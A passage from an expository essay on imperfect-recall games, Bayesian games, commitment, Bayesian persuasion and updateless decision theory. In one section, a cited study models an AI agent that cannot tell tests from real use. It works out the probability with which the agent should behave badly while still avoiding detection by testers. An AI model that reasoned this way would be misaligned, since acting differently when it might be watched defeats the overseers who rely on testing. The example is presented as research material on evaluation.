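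With some kinds of forgetting, an agent can still find its best plan in polynomial time. One such kind is A-loss recall, where the agent forgets earlier observations only when it also forgets some of its own actions. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) extends this result to a larger class of games by changing the order in which the agent makes its choices. Working out how much a better memory might be worth is harder. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest factor by which perfect recall could multiply the agent's best payoff if the payoffs at the leaves could be any non-negative numbers. Even without absentmindedness, deciding whether this factor reaches a given size is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP.

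### Several players, and which payoff to count

In the police chase, absentmindedness left the players without a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. A penalty shoot-out from the 2024 paper has no such equilibrium either, and there the shooter forgets only a single choice. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two picks match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Neither player can favour a side in equilibrium, because the other would exploit it. But a shooter who randomises evenly at both moments mismatches half the time, and would do better by always picking the same side.

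Tewolde and colleagues prove that distinguishing games with such an equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for two-player zero-sum games. Evidential equilibria may also fail to exist when a player is absentminded, and deciding whether one exists is equally hard. Causal equilibria always exist, and finding one belongs to the same complexity class, PPAD, as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game without forgetting.

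The 2024 paper also takes a position on how an agent should measure the gain from changing an action. In a version of the game of two forgotten choices where the agent remembers its first choice, it plans to go right both times but goes left at first with a small probability ε. Even after going left, it plans to go right next. At that point, switching its second choice to left raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Judged ex ante, the same switch raises its expected payoff by only ε, because the agent goes left at first only with that probability.

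Tewolde and colleagues think the first measure may suit humans, who care about what happens to their present selves. For AI systems and teams they prefer the ex ante measure, because such an agent should care how its action affects the overall result, even if it controls only one action at a time. They add that the ex ante measure has a technical advantage, since the agent needs no beliefs about information sets that its strategy never reaches.

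This argument is about what designers want from a system, and it is persuasive where the overall result is what they care about. It has a drawback when solutions are only approximate. A tolerance of 0.01 in the ex ante payoff allows the agent to lose a whole unit of payoff at a place it reaches less than once in a hundred runs. With exact solutions, what the agent does at a place it never reaches makes no difference to the ex ante payoff.

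### What local search finds in practice

The 2026 study by Tewolde and colleagues tests algorithms on 61 decision problems with up to about 23 million nodes. Some are random trees. In others, which resemble the game Battleship, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and, to protect privacy, must forget every unsuitable person it has examined.

A third group concerns the testing of AI agents in simulation. The agent cannot tell a test from real use, and does not remember earlier tests. In the simplest example it gets 10 for behaving badly in real use and 1 for behaving well, but bad behaviour in a test ends the game with 0. The tester runs at most two tests, each with probability 4/5. If the tester decides afresh before each test, an agent that behaves well with probability g has an expected payoff of

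(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The first factor is the payoff from real use, and the second is the probability of reaching real use. The best plan is g ≈ 0.55, worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2 and is a local maximum, so a search that starts with g below about 0.02 ends there.

The study uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find the global optimum. Gurobi stops only when it has established that no plan is better, up to a small tolerance. The other methods look for KKT points. Gradient descent, run here as ascent, repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, by a step whose size the user has to set. AMSGrad is a version that adapts the step size. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the current mixture. It then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals,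 and needs no step size. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

| Method | Converged (% of problems) | Matched the best payoff any method found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| RM+ | 90.2 | 70.5 |

Most of the problems had a time limit of four hours. Gurobi finished no testing problem with more than about 100,000 nodes, and no other problem with more than about 20,000. On a testing problem with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took an hour and 42 minutes, gradient descent took five seconds, and regret matching took less than three seconds. Each found a plan worth 10.44.

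In the study's experiments, regret matching consistently beat gradient descent and was often orders of magnitude faster. Its advantage over AMSGrad was less clear, since AMSGrad converged most often, although AMSGrad's result on each problem was the best of 27 settings. In a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a plan worth 15.87. Regret matching took almost two and a half hours but found one worth 16.36, and gradient descent had not converged after four hours. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues later proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) that RM+ converges to strategies that pass the causal test. Plain regret matching can take exponentially long to converge.

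None of these local methods is guaranteed to find the best plan. On the testing and search problems that Gurobi could solve, they matched its payoff. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a plan with a payoff of 0.69, while regret matching typically reached 0.65 and gradient descent 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also construct payoff functions on which all the local methods usually fail. One example is 10(x²⁰ − 0.1)², which has a payoff of 8.1 at x = 1. From a random starting point, a local search has an 89 per cent chance of moving towards x = 0, where the payoff is 0.1.

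*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* describes a method that does provide guarantees. To prove that no plan is worth more than some number t, it writes t minus the payoff in a form that cannot be negative, such as a sum of squares. For the absentminded driver, one line is enough:

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3. In larger problems the method searches for the smallest upper bound t that it can prove this way, and allows more complicated expressions at each new level. These bounds approach the best ex ante payoff, and without absentmindedness they reach it at a level that depends on the number of information sets. But the calculation grows with every level, so in large trees the guarantee can take too long to compute.

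## Choosing a strategy before learning one's type in Bayesian games

In most economic models, players forget nothing but still choose complete strategies in advance. The usual setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player knows something that the others don't. A strategy specifies what a player will do for each piece of private information they might have, so choosing one before play closely resembles following updateless decision theory. Whether the two are equivalent depends on whether choosing before learning this information ever changes the choice.

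### An opening lottery over types

Until the 1960s, game theorists had little to say about players who don't fully know the rules of their game, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributes this to an infinite regress of beliefs. The price the first firm sets depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, on what it thinks the rival believes about the first firm's costs, on what it thinks the rival thinks it believes, and so on.

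Harsanyi's solution is to add a chance move at the start of the game. This move assigns each player a type. The type covers everything the player knows privately, including how much it knows about the others. All the players know the joint probabilities of the types, but each sees only its own type. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about the outcome of a chance move, which game theory could already handle.

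A strategy in the enlarged game assigns an action to each of the player's possible types, so a player with k possible types needs k instructions.

The lottery that assigns types may or may not be a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, points out that the same mathematics can represent either an actual chance move that players observe differently or players' ignorance of one another's characteristics. Poker players can choose a strategy before they see their cards, but a firm with high costs may always have had them and known it, so it may never have been able to plan for both high and low costs.

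### Before, between and after

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a rival's market. Each firm is equally likely to have low or high costs, independently of the other, and knows only its own costs. A high-cost rival accepts the newcomer, while a low-cost rival starts a price war. Staying out pays 0, and entering pays the following amounts.

| | Rival accepts entry | Rival starts a price war | Average |
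|---|---|---|---|
| Firm has low costs | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Firm has high costs | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Before learning its costs (ex ante), the firm can compare four pure strategies. Entering only with low costs has an expected payoff of ½·2 + ½·0 = 1. Always entering and never entering both have an expected payoff of 0, and entering only with high costs has an expected payoff of −1.

The firm makes an interim judgement after learning its own costs but not its rival's. It expects 2 from entering with low costs and −2 with high costs, so it enters only if its costs are low.

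An ex post judgement takes both firms' types into account. A low-cost firm that enters and meets a price war loses 2 and would have done better to stay out, even though entering was the right choice given what it knew.

The best ex ante strategy and the best interim choices agree here, and this doesn't depend on the numbers. Hold the other players' strategies fixed. Let P(t) be the probability that the player has type t, and let V(a | t) be the payoff that type t expects from action a, averaged over what the others' types may be. The ex ante payoff of a strategy s is then

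U(s) = Σ P(t) × V(s(t) | t),

where the sum runs over the player's own types. Each term contains the action of only one type. Changing what the firm would do with high costs has no effect on the low-cost term, so the firm can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. The best plan therefore consists of each type's best action. Conversely, if some type had a better action than the one in the plan, switching to it would raise the ex ante payoff by P(t) times that type's gain. The only exception is a type with probability zero, whose action makes no difference to the sum.

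Harsanyi states the same result, with the same exception. The result means that a player gains nothing by planning in advance, provided it correctly works out its best action when it has to act.

Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a version of the model with no planner. Each type is a separate player, so two firms with two possible cost levels each become four players. A lottery then picks one player for each firm to be active, and the others get 0. This multiplies each type's expected payoff by its probability of being active, P(t), but doesn't change its best action. Harsanyi regards the two versions as essentially equivalent, though Selten's has the advantage of working even when the players' beliefs don't fit any single set of starting probabilities, in which case they have no common ex ante point of view.

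Harsanyi did not think that players really choose before the lottery. He calls it unrealistic to assume that a player exists for a while without knowing its type, and says that a player's conditional expectation, given its type, will govern its choice. His 1968 paper *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* distinguishes games with "delayed commitment" from those with "immediate commitment". Bayesian games have delayed commitment, but the normal form, which lists only complete strategies and their ex ante payoffs, treats them as if commitment were immediate. The paper uses a cooperative game, where players can make binding agreements, to show that this can misrepresent the game. Before the lottery, a player might agree to accept less as one type in return for more as another, but a player who already knows that it is the type that would get less has no reason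 to agree.

Harsanyi, who used complete strategies to model games with private information, also warned against assuming that players literally choose them before learning their types. In ordinary Bayesian games, he could use ex ante payoffs for convenience while still holding that players act on what they know.

### When one type's payoff depends on another's action

The separation argument holds the other players' strategies fixed, which is reasonable if they respond only to what the player does. If they respond to what the player would do in other circumstances, V depends on the whole strategy s as well as on the action s(t), and the firm can no longer maximise the sum one type at a time.

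Suppose the rival can read the firm's strategy before either of them learns the firm's costs. The rival prepares for a price war only if the strategy gives the firm some chance of staying out. If the firm's strategy is to enter whatever its costs, it never faces a price war, and the strategy is worth ½·6 + ½·(−1) = 2.5. No other strategy is worth more than 1. But if the firm then learns that its costs are high, it would rather stay out and get 0 than enter and get −1.

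The high-cost firm only loses by entering, but its entry is worthwhile ex ante because it raises the low-cost firm's expected payoff from 2 to 6. Perfect recall doesn't remove the conflict, because the earlier result that an agent with perfect recall never wants to change its best plan also assumed that the rest of the world's behaviour was fixed.

Updateless decision theorists often use a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor pays an agent in one state according to what the agent would give up in another. A player's strategy can also become known without a predictor. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* builds on Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of letting players submit computer programs that read each other's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation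 to mutual defection. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both cooperate and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

The sum can also fail to separate when nobody observes anything, if two types share a later instruction. This happens in the match-nature game and the safe-or-bold tree. Unlike the firm, the agents in both have trouble because their types can't coordinate, and a better memory would help them.

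### Commitment in economics

Game theorists treat the problem of an observed strategy as one of commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it and convinces the enemy it won't retreat.

Heinrich von Stackelberg had described a similar advantage in 1934, in a market where one producer sets its output first and another responds. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. The leader does best by producing 6, the follower responds with 3, and the leader earns 18. If the two producers chose at the same time, each would produce 4 and earn 16. But once the follower has settled on 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5. The leader benefits from going first only if it can't change its first choice, or if the follower thinks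 it can't.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied the idea to government policy in 1977. A government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain can say it will never pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, its best option is to protect their houses. People decide whether to build by predicting what the government would do afterwards, so they build despite the announcement.

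### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a simple numerical example of commitment. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially assign probability 0.3 to guilt.

Without further information, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor discloses everything, she convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can double the conviction rate by committing to a partly informative policy. He reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a randomly chosen 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. For 100 typical defendants, the reports are as follows.

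| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After a "guilty" report, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 30/60, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows the policy and why the prosecutor chose it. No policy can produce more convictions, because at least half of those she convicts must be guilty and only 30 in every 100 defendants are.

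In the original story, the prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their model also covers someone who knows all the facts and commits to a rule for disclosing them, as a school does when it adopts a coarse grading scale.

A prosecutor who knows the facts is tempted to break his policy. The policy requires him to report "innocent" for 40 of the defendants, which guarantees their acquittal. If the judge trusts the policy, the prosecutor could get them convicted by reporting "guilty" instead. But a prosecutor who always did this would report "guilty" for all 100 defendants. A judge who expected this would learn nothing from the reports and would acquit everyone.

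The prosecutor's payoff doesn't separate because each report's meaning depends on his whole policy. An honest report about one of the 40 gains him nothing in that case, but it makes his "guilty" reports believable in the other 60.

Hard evidence can sometimes replace a promise to disclose. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes stay the same if the sender sees the result privately and may conceal it, so long as the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose and the sender can't falsify what it discloses. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart 2025) studies a sender who gathers evidence privately and a receiver who doesn't know how many experiments the sender can run. Under general conditions, the sender can still get the same payoff as with full commitment.

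Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank issues an official report to a firm that is deciding how much to invest, but with some probability the country's leader chooses the message. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory experiment with a similar structure. The sender picks a disclosure rule, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour of a ball and may secretly revise the rule. The message follows the original rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise.

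Under this arrangement, the prosecutor can still obtain convictions in 60 per cent of cases if ρ is at least 4/7. He does so by committing to a more honest rule, which offsets his later exaggeration. At ρ = 0.8, for instance, he commits to reporting "guilty" for only 2/7 of the innocent defendants, and his revisions bring the total to 0.8 × 2/7 + 0.2 × 1 = 3/7. If ρ is below 4/7, the revised reports alone would add more than 30 innocent defendants to the 30 guilty ones, so the judge never convicts.

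### Whether the gains support a new theory of choice

Economists who assume commitment usually say what could provide it. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention contracts, reputation and the public registration of clinical trials. For the prosecutor in their example, they cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 US Supreme Court decision requiring prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Duke University's teaching slides, *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), call disclosure ex ante only if the sender commits to a rule before seeing any signal, and suggest that such models suit mandatory accounting rules.

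If nothing binds the sender to the policy, economists normally treat the tempting deviation as rational and look for an equilibrium in which the receiver expects it. They don't say that a prosecutor who exaggerates has reasoned badly. He would benefit from being committed to the best ex ante policy, but he needs a law or a reputation to hold him to it.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this distinction against the claim that agents who follow updateless decision theory or related theories will outperform those who follow causal decision theory. If a policy is best ex ante, a causal decision theorist can also recognize this and commit to it, because committing causes other people to expect it. The policy's gains therefore don't show that an agent who made no commitment should act the same way. DiGiovanni adds that if success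 means having the highest ex ante expected payoff, it is trivial that updateless decision theory succeeds best.

The commenter interstice replied that a causal decision theorist who makes every worthwhile commitment will end up behaving like the rival agents, which seems to favour the rival theories. An agent that can't foresee which problems it will meet even has a reason to commit in general terms. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, thought it fair to call causal decision theory outcompeted if causal agents often turn themselves into followers of another theory.

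DiGiovanni answers that the two kinds of agent still behave differently where a commitment could not have influenced anyone. An agent benefits from a commitment when other people detect it and respond favorably. If the agent never had a chance to affect what they believed, it gets no such benefit from acting on a commitment it would have been good to make. For example, a negotiator who asks for only a fair share because of a commitment the other side never saw may get less.

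This answer works when the other player can't tell what the agent will do. It is weaker when the other player predicts the agent accurately but the agent has never had a chance to commit. If the rival in the entry example can read the firm's dispositions, a firm that is already disposed to enter with high costs gets the 2.5 without binding itself at any particular moment. One could call that disposition a commitment or a way of deciding, and the two sides of the debate disagree partly about whether these are different things.

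DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* gives the position a philosophical basis, taken from Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*. Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, a person's relation to their later self is not importantly different from their relation to someone else. On this view, an earlier self that can bind the later one to a better policy should do so, which leaves the later self nothing to decide. But if the earlier self only forms an intention, the later self is not bound and should do what is best given its new information. DiGiovanni considers the objection that the later self is really choosing a policy, and that the policy that was best in advance is still best. He replies that it is best only by the earlier probabilities, so the objection assumes that the agent should keep using them, which is the point in dispute.

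Much then depends on whether a resolution can bind. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a single commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This is said to lead to the same choices as functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, without requiring anyone to call each of those choices rational. According to the post, people can make such a commitment just by resolving to, as they might resolve to get up early. DiGiovanni doubts this. Resolving to go to the gym works partly because the later self also sees some point in going, which may not be true of someone asked to leave behind money they can plainly see.

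Critics also object that an agent shouldn't need to bind itself. A 2026 exchange discussed this objection in the case of people who hold ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, and who may therefore turn down two bets that together guarantee a profit. One commenter posted an argument, drafted with the language model Claude, that an agent has defective beliefs if it must bind itself to avoid such an outcome. DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, replied that the example shows only that one should commit to avoiding sure losses, not what one should believe.

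Commitment can't explain every case in which people recommend updateless choice. DiGiovanni complains that some people apply it to questions about their own existence, where no earlier self existed to bind the later one. A firm that has always known its costs are high also had no earlier chance to commit, since the opening lottery in its Bayesian game is only a modelling device. If the firm should enter because entering is part of the best plan as judged before the lottery, that can't be because it once committed to entering.

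## What updateless decision theory tells an agent to do

Under updateless decision theory, the high-cost firm whose rival can read its strategy should enter the market, even though it never had a chance to commit to entering.

### An agent as a program

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" without publishing it, so Dai built an alternative from ideas already under discussion on the forum.

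Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. The world is also a program, and it runs S as a subroutine. By choosing Y, the agent determines what happens wherever the world-program calls S with input X or runs another program that must logically give the same output.

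The agent may not know which program its world is, so it has a list of candidates and a utility function over the ways they could all run. It also can't work out every consequence of its choice, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to those consequences. Dai leaves how the subroutine works as an open problem.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. Let E be a complete history of all the candidate programs, U(E) its utility, and M(X, Y, E) the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent returns Y on input X. Then

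value of Y on input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the histories, and the agent returns the Y with the highest value. The input X identifies the output that the agent is choosing. It doesn't remove any histories from the sum, so those in which the agent never receives X keep their weight. If the choice of Y makes no difference to them, they add the same amount to every option and the agent can ignore them.

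### With and without conditioning

The rule is easier to compare with ordinary decision theory in its later form, which ranks policies. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(w, π) the utility of following policy π in that world. The agent finds

π\* = the policy π with the highest Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

and on observing o it does whatever π\* prescribes for o. An ordinary agent conditions on o first. It then chooses

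a\* = the action a with the highest Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a).

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes the theory as leaving out the conditioning step. On this account, an agent should choose the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility, and "that's all there is to it".

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability q that the next ball will be red, and it scores log q if the ball is red and log(1 − q) if it is white. For each possible history h of earlier draws, the expected score contains the term

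P(h) × [r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q)],

where r is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. No other prediction appears in that term, so the agent can maximise it separately, and the best q is r. If the first ball is red, the best policy gives 4/9 for the next one, just as Bayes' rule does.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two rules come apart in a problem that Vladimir Nesov had posted earlier in 2009. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a perfectly honest predictor called Omega, which tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game when the coin has already landed tails. (A commenter on the post points out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar problem, devised by someone named Korff, in 2007.)

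Let x be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay on tails and 0 if it is to refuse. In dollars, the policy's expected value is

½ × (−100x) + ½ × (10,000x) = 4,950x.

Paying is therefore worth $4,950 in expectation before the coin toss, and refusing is worth nothing. But for an agent that conditions on tails, the expected payoff is −100x, so paying only loses money.

The term ½ × 10,000x breaks separability. It is the heads term, but it contains the agent's action on tails, even though nobody asks the agent for anything on heads. In an ordinary Bayesian game, each type's term contains only that type's own action. If Omega paid the $10,000 regardless of the agent's policy, the heads term would be a constant and an updateless agent would refuse to pay too.

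Dai wrote the problem as a short program, with the sides of the coin swapped. On one side, the program calls S directly to see whether the agent hands over the money. On the other, it calls Omega's predictor, which predicts what S would do. The agent's answer affects the outcome on both sides, as long as the prediction is accurate enough. If Omega is right with probability r whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing 5,000(1 − r), so r only has to exceed 0.505 for paying to be better.

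Causal and evidential decision theorists can also find paying attractive, depending on when they have to decide. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) distinguishes three possible moments of decision, assuming that Omega predicts from a detailed scan of the agent.

| When the agent has to decide | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
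| After the scan, before learning how the coin landed | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| After learning that it landed tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The causal agent stops favouring payment once it can no longer influence the prediction, and the evidential agent stops once it knows it can't get the reward. The results in the table also depend on the agents being sure they aren't the copy inside Omega's simulation. If they thought they might be, both could have a reason to pay even after seeing tails.

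Nesov rules out a prior commitment, since the agent learns of the game only after the toss. In a postscript he also supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost every world, so that almost no version of the agent receives the $10,000.

A commenter on Nesov's post adds a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If the prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, the expected value in advance is $4,950(1 − p) for paying Omega and $10,000p for refusing. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An agent standing in front of Omega knows that it hasn't met No-mega, but updateless decision theory still counts No-mega's payment at its prior probability. One reader found this plainly wrong and asked, "why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" Anyone who recommends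 paying therefore has to explain which prior the agent should use, and from how far back.

### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's original rule, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses an output for one input at a time. In 2010 Dai noticed that an agent following it can fail to coordinate with itself. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (Dai, 2019) restates the problem. Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

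Suppose copy 1 follows UDT 1.0 and considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. It might conclude that copy 2 would also choose A. By symmetry, copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did, so both options look worthless. Copy 1 might instead conclude that copy 2 would choose the opposite option. Then A and B both look worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, so they get nothing.

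An agent following UDT 1.0 can succeed if its mathematical intuition already assigns a high probability to copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B. Each copy then does best by making the choice expected of it, but the decision rule does not supply that expectation.

Dai's revision, UDT 1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare complete policies. In McAllister's notation, the value of a policy f is

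Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and X no longer appears. The agent finds the best f, and only then looks up what f prescribes for its actual input. With two numbers and two options there are four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | A | A | $0 |
| Both B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way and each does its part of the same policy. Two agents with different programs might break the tie differently.

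In another example from the wiki, the agent can coordinate on the wrong option. It sees a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose an agent following UDT 1.0 thinks that, whatever it chooses now, it would choose $10 on the other side with probability k. Choosing $10 is then worth 10k and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − k), so it chooses $10 if k is above 2/3. If it does so on both sides, it gets half the available payoff, like the forgetful agent whose action-optimal plan was to go left twice. An agent following UDT 1.1 compares the two consistent policies directly and chooses $20.

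UDT 1.1 requires a much larger search than UDT 1.0. An agent with two actions and 30 possible observations computes 60 action values under UDT 1.0, but compares more than a billion policies under UDT 1.1.

Dai sketched a further version, UDT2, in 2011 but wasn't very happy with it. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so, because other agents may respond to its thinking time as well as its decision.

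### What "updateless" can mean

People use the word "updateless" for three claims that don't stand or fall together:

- An agent should rank policies by its prior.
- It should act on that ranking even if it never committed itself to doing so.
- It should do this even when the uncertainty in its prior concerns facts that it could compute.

Someone can accept the ranking and still agree with DiGiovanni that an agent that has made no commitment should act on its present beliefs and refuse to pay Omega.

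Dai goes further. The program in the 2009 post made no promise before it received its input, and it returns the output with the highest value anyway. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a rule with the same feature, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A draft of his article dates from May 2009, three months before Dai's post. The rule ranks complete strategies by

Σ (initial probability of w, given the strategy) × (initial utility of w),

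and the agent performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. Meacham notes that this requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

Meacham introduces cohesive decision theory in response to a defence of standard decision theory by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They argued that if a theory leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in that inability and not in the theory. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem. The fact that such an agent would do well doesn't excuse bad advice to one who can't bind itself. The defence would work if every decision rule led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster, but cohesive decision theory doesn't.

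Meacham also answers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities, not its initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, he says, the objection is circular. DiGiovanni makes the same charge against the other side, and both seem to be right. Meacham would choose the rule that gives the intuitively correct answers, but intuitions differ about counterfactual mugging.

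AlephNeil gives a different reason for acting on the ranking. In AlephNeil's view, all possible outcomes of a chance event occur in parallel universes, and there is no special fact about which of them is present. Paying the $100 then benefits a real version of the agent on the heads side. Nesov's deterministic coin is a problem for this argument, because it leaves almost no worlds where anyone gets the reward. Dai's post offers the extravagant suggestion that, by default, an agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically.

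Whether an agent has reason to regret paying depends on what it wants. It has none if it cares about both sides of the coin in proportion to their prior probabilities, but it does if it wants money for itself on the side where it finds itself. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, acknowledges that the theory implicitly assumes away such self-centred values, and that humans seem to have them. This weakens the case for applying the theory to people more than the case for building it into a machine whose designers choose its values.

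The claim about computable facts has the fewest clear supporters. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit may give each parity a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 under its prior. It then computes the digit and finds that it is odd. After tails, the agent could still think that the coin might have landed heads, but the digit could never have been even. To pay anyway, the agent has to be updateless about logical uncertainty as well.

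Dai's 2009 formula doesn't determine whether the agent should pay. If its mathematical intuition has already computed the digit, the even case gets no weight and the agent refuses. With a less advanced intuition, it may pay. AlephNeil leaves logical uncertainty out of the theory's definition. Having the agent choose its policy before it computes anything would restore the advance point of view, but the agent would then have to rely on very poor beliefs about mathematics. In the 2023 post, Dai wrote that it isn't clear how to make the obvious form of logical updatelessness work, and was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track. A commenter working with Abram Demski replied that the two had spent several months trying to formalise the idea and had run into some of the same problems.

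## Predictors and copies drawn into the game tree

Updateless decision theory is easier to state exactly when the agent is unsure only about ordinary chance events and not about mathematics. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed a standard game-theoretic model for such problems in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014). The model is a one-player game tree with chance moves, information sets and imperfect recall, and the solution is the behavioural strategy with the highest ex ante expected payoff.

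The post replied to Benja's *SUDT* (2014), another simplified version of the theory, which lists the possible worlds and gives the outcome of each policy in each one. cousin_it had asked how such a list could include a coin that Omega tosses in response to the agent's action. A game tree can include one because chance moves can come at any point.

Once the game tree is drawn, one can calculate the best strategy. Drawing the tree is harder, especially deciding which events are the agent's choices. This difficulty doesn't arise in the absentminded driver problem, because the driver makes every choice and the tree was already in the literature. cousin_it finds it strange that anyone disputes that the best strategy there is the best.

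### Several people as one player

In a problem by the forum member Psy-Kosh, ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go to separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin to determine whether one randomly chosen person becomes a decider (heads) or nine do (tails). Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". The donation depends on the coin and the answers.

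| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

If the ten agree in advance to say yea, the expected donation is ½·100 + ½·1,000 = $550. If they agree to say nay, it is $700. But someone who learns that they are a decider should think tails is 90 per cent likely, and yea then seems to be worth 0.1·100 + 0.9·1,000 = $910. Halfers and thirders do not disagree here, since the problem involves no forgetting or copying.

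cousin_it draws this as a one-player game by putting the deciders' choices one after another and giving them all to a single player. Game theorists do the same with teams whose members cannot communicate, and Tewolde and colleagues call the combined player a "meta-player". Each of the ten people knows which one they are, so the natural tree has ten information sets, one for each person who might become a decider. A pure strategy assigns yea to some number k of the ten.

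| Number assigned yea | Expected donation |
|---|---|
| 0 | $700 |
| 1 | $355 |
| 2 to 8 | $290 falling to $110 |
| 9 | $130 |
| 10 | $550 |

Nobody acts twice, so randomising cannot help, and "nay" for everyone is the best plan. Treating the ten as interchangeable gives the same answer. All the choices then lie in one information set, and if each decider says yea with probability y, the expected donation is

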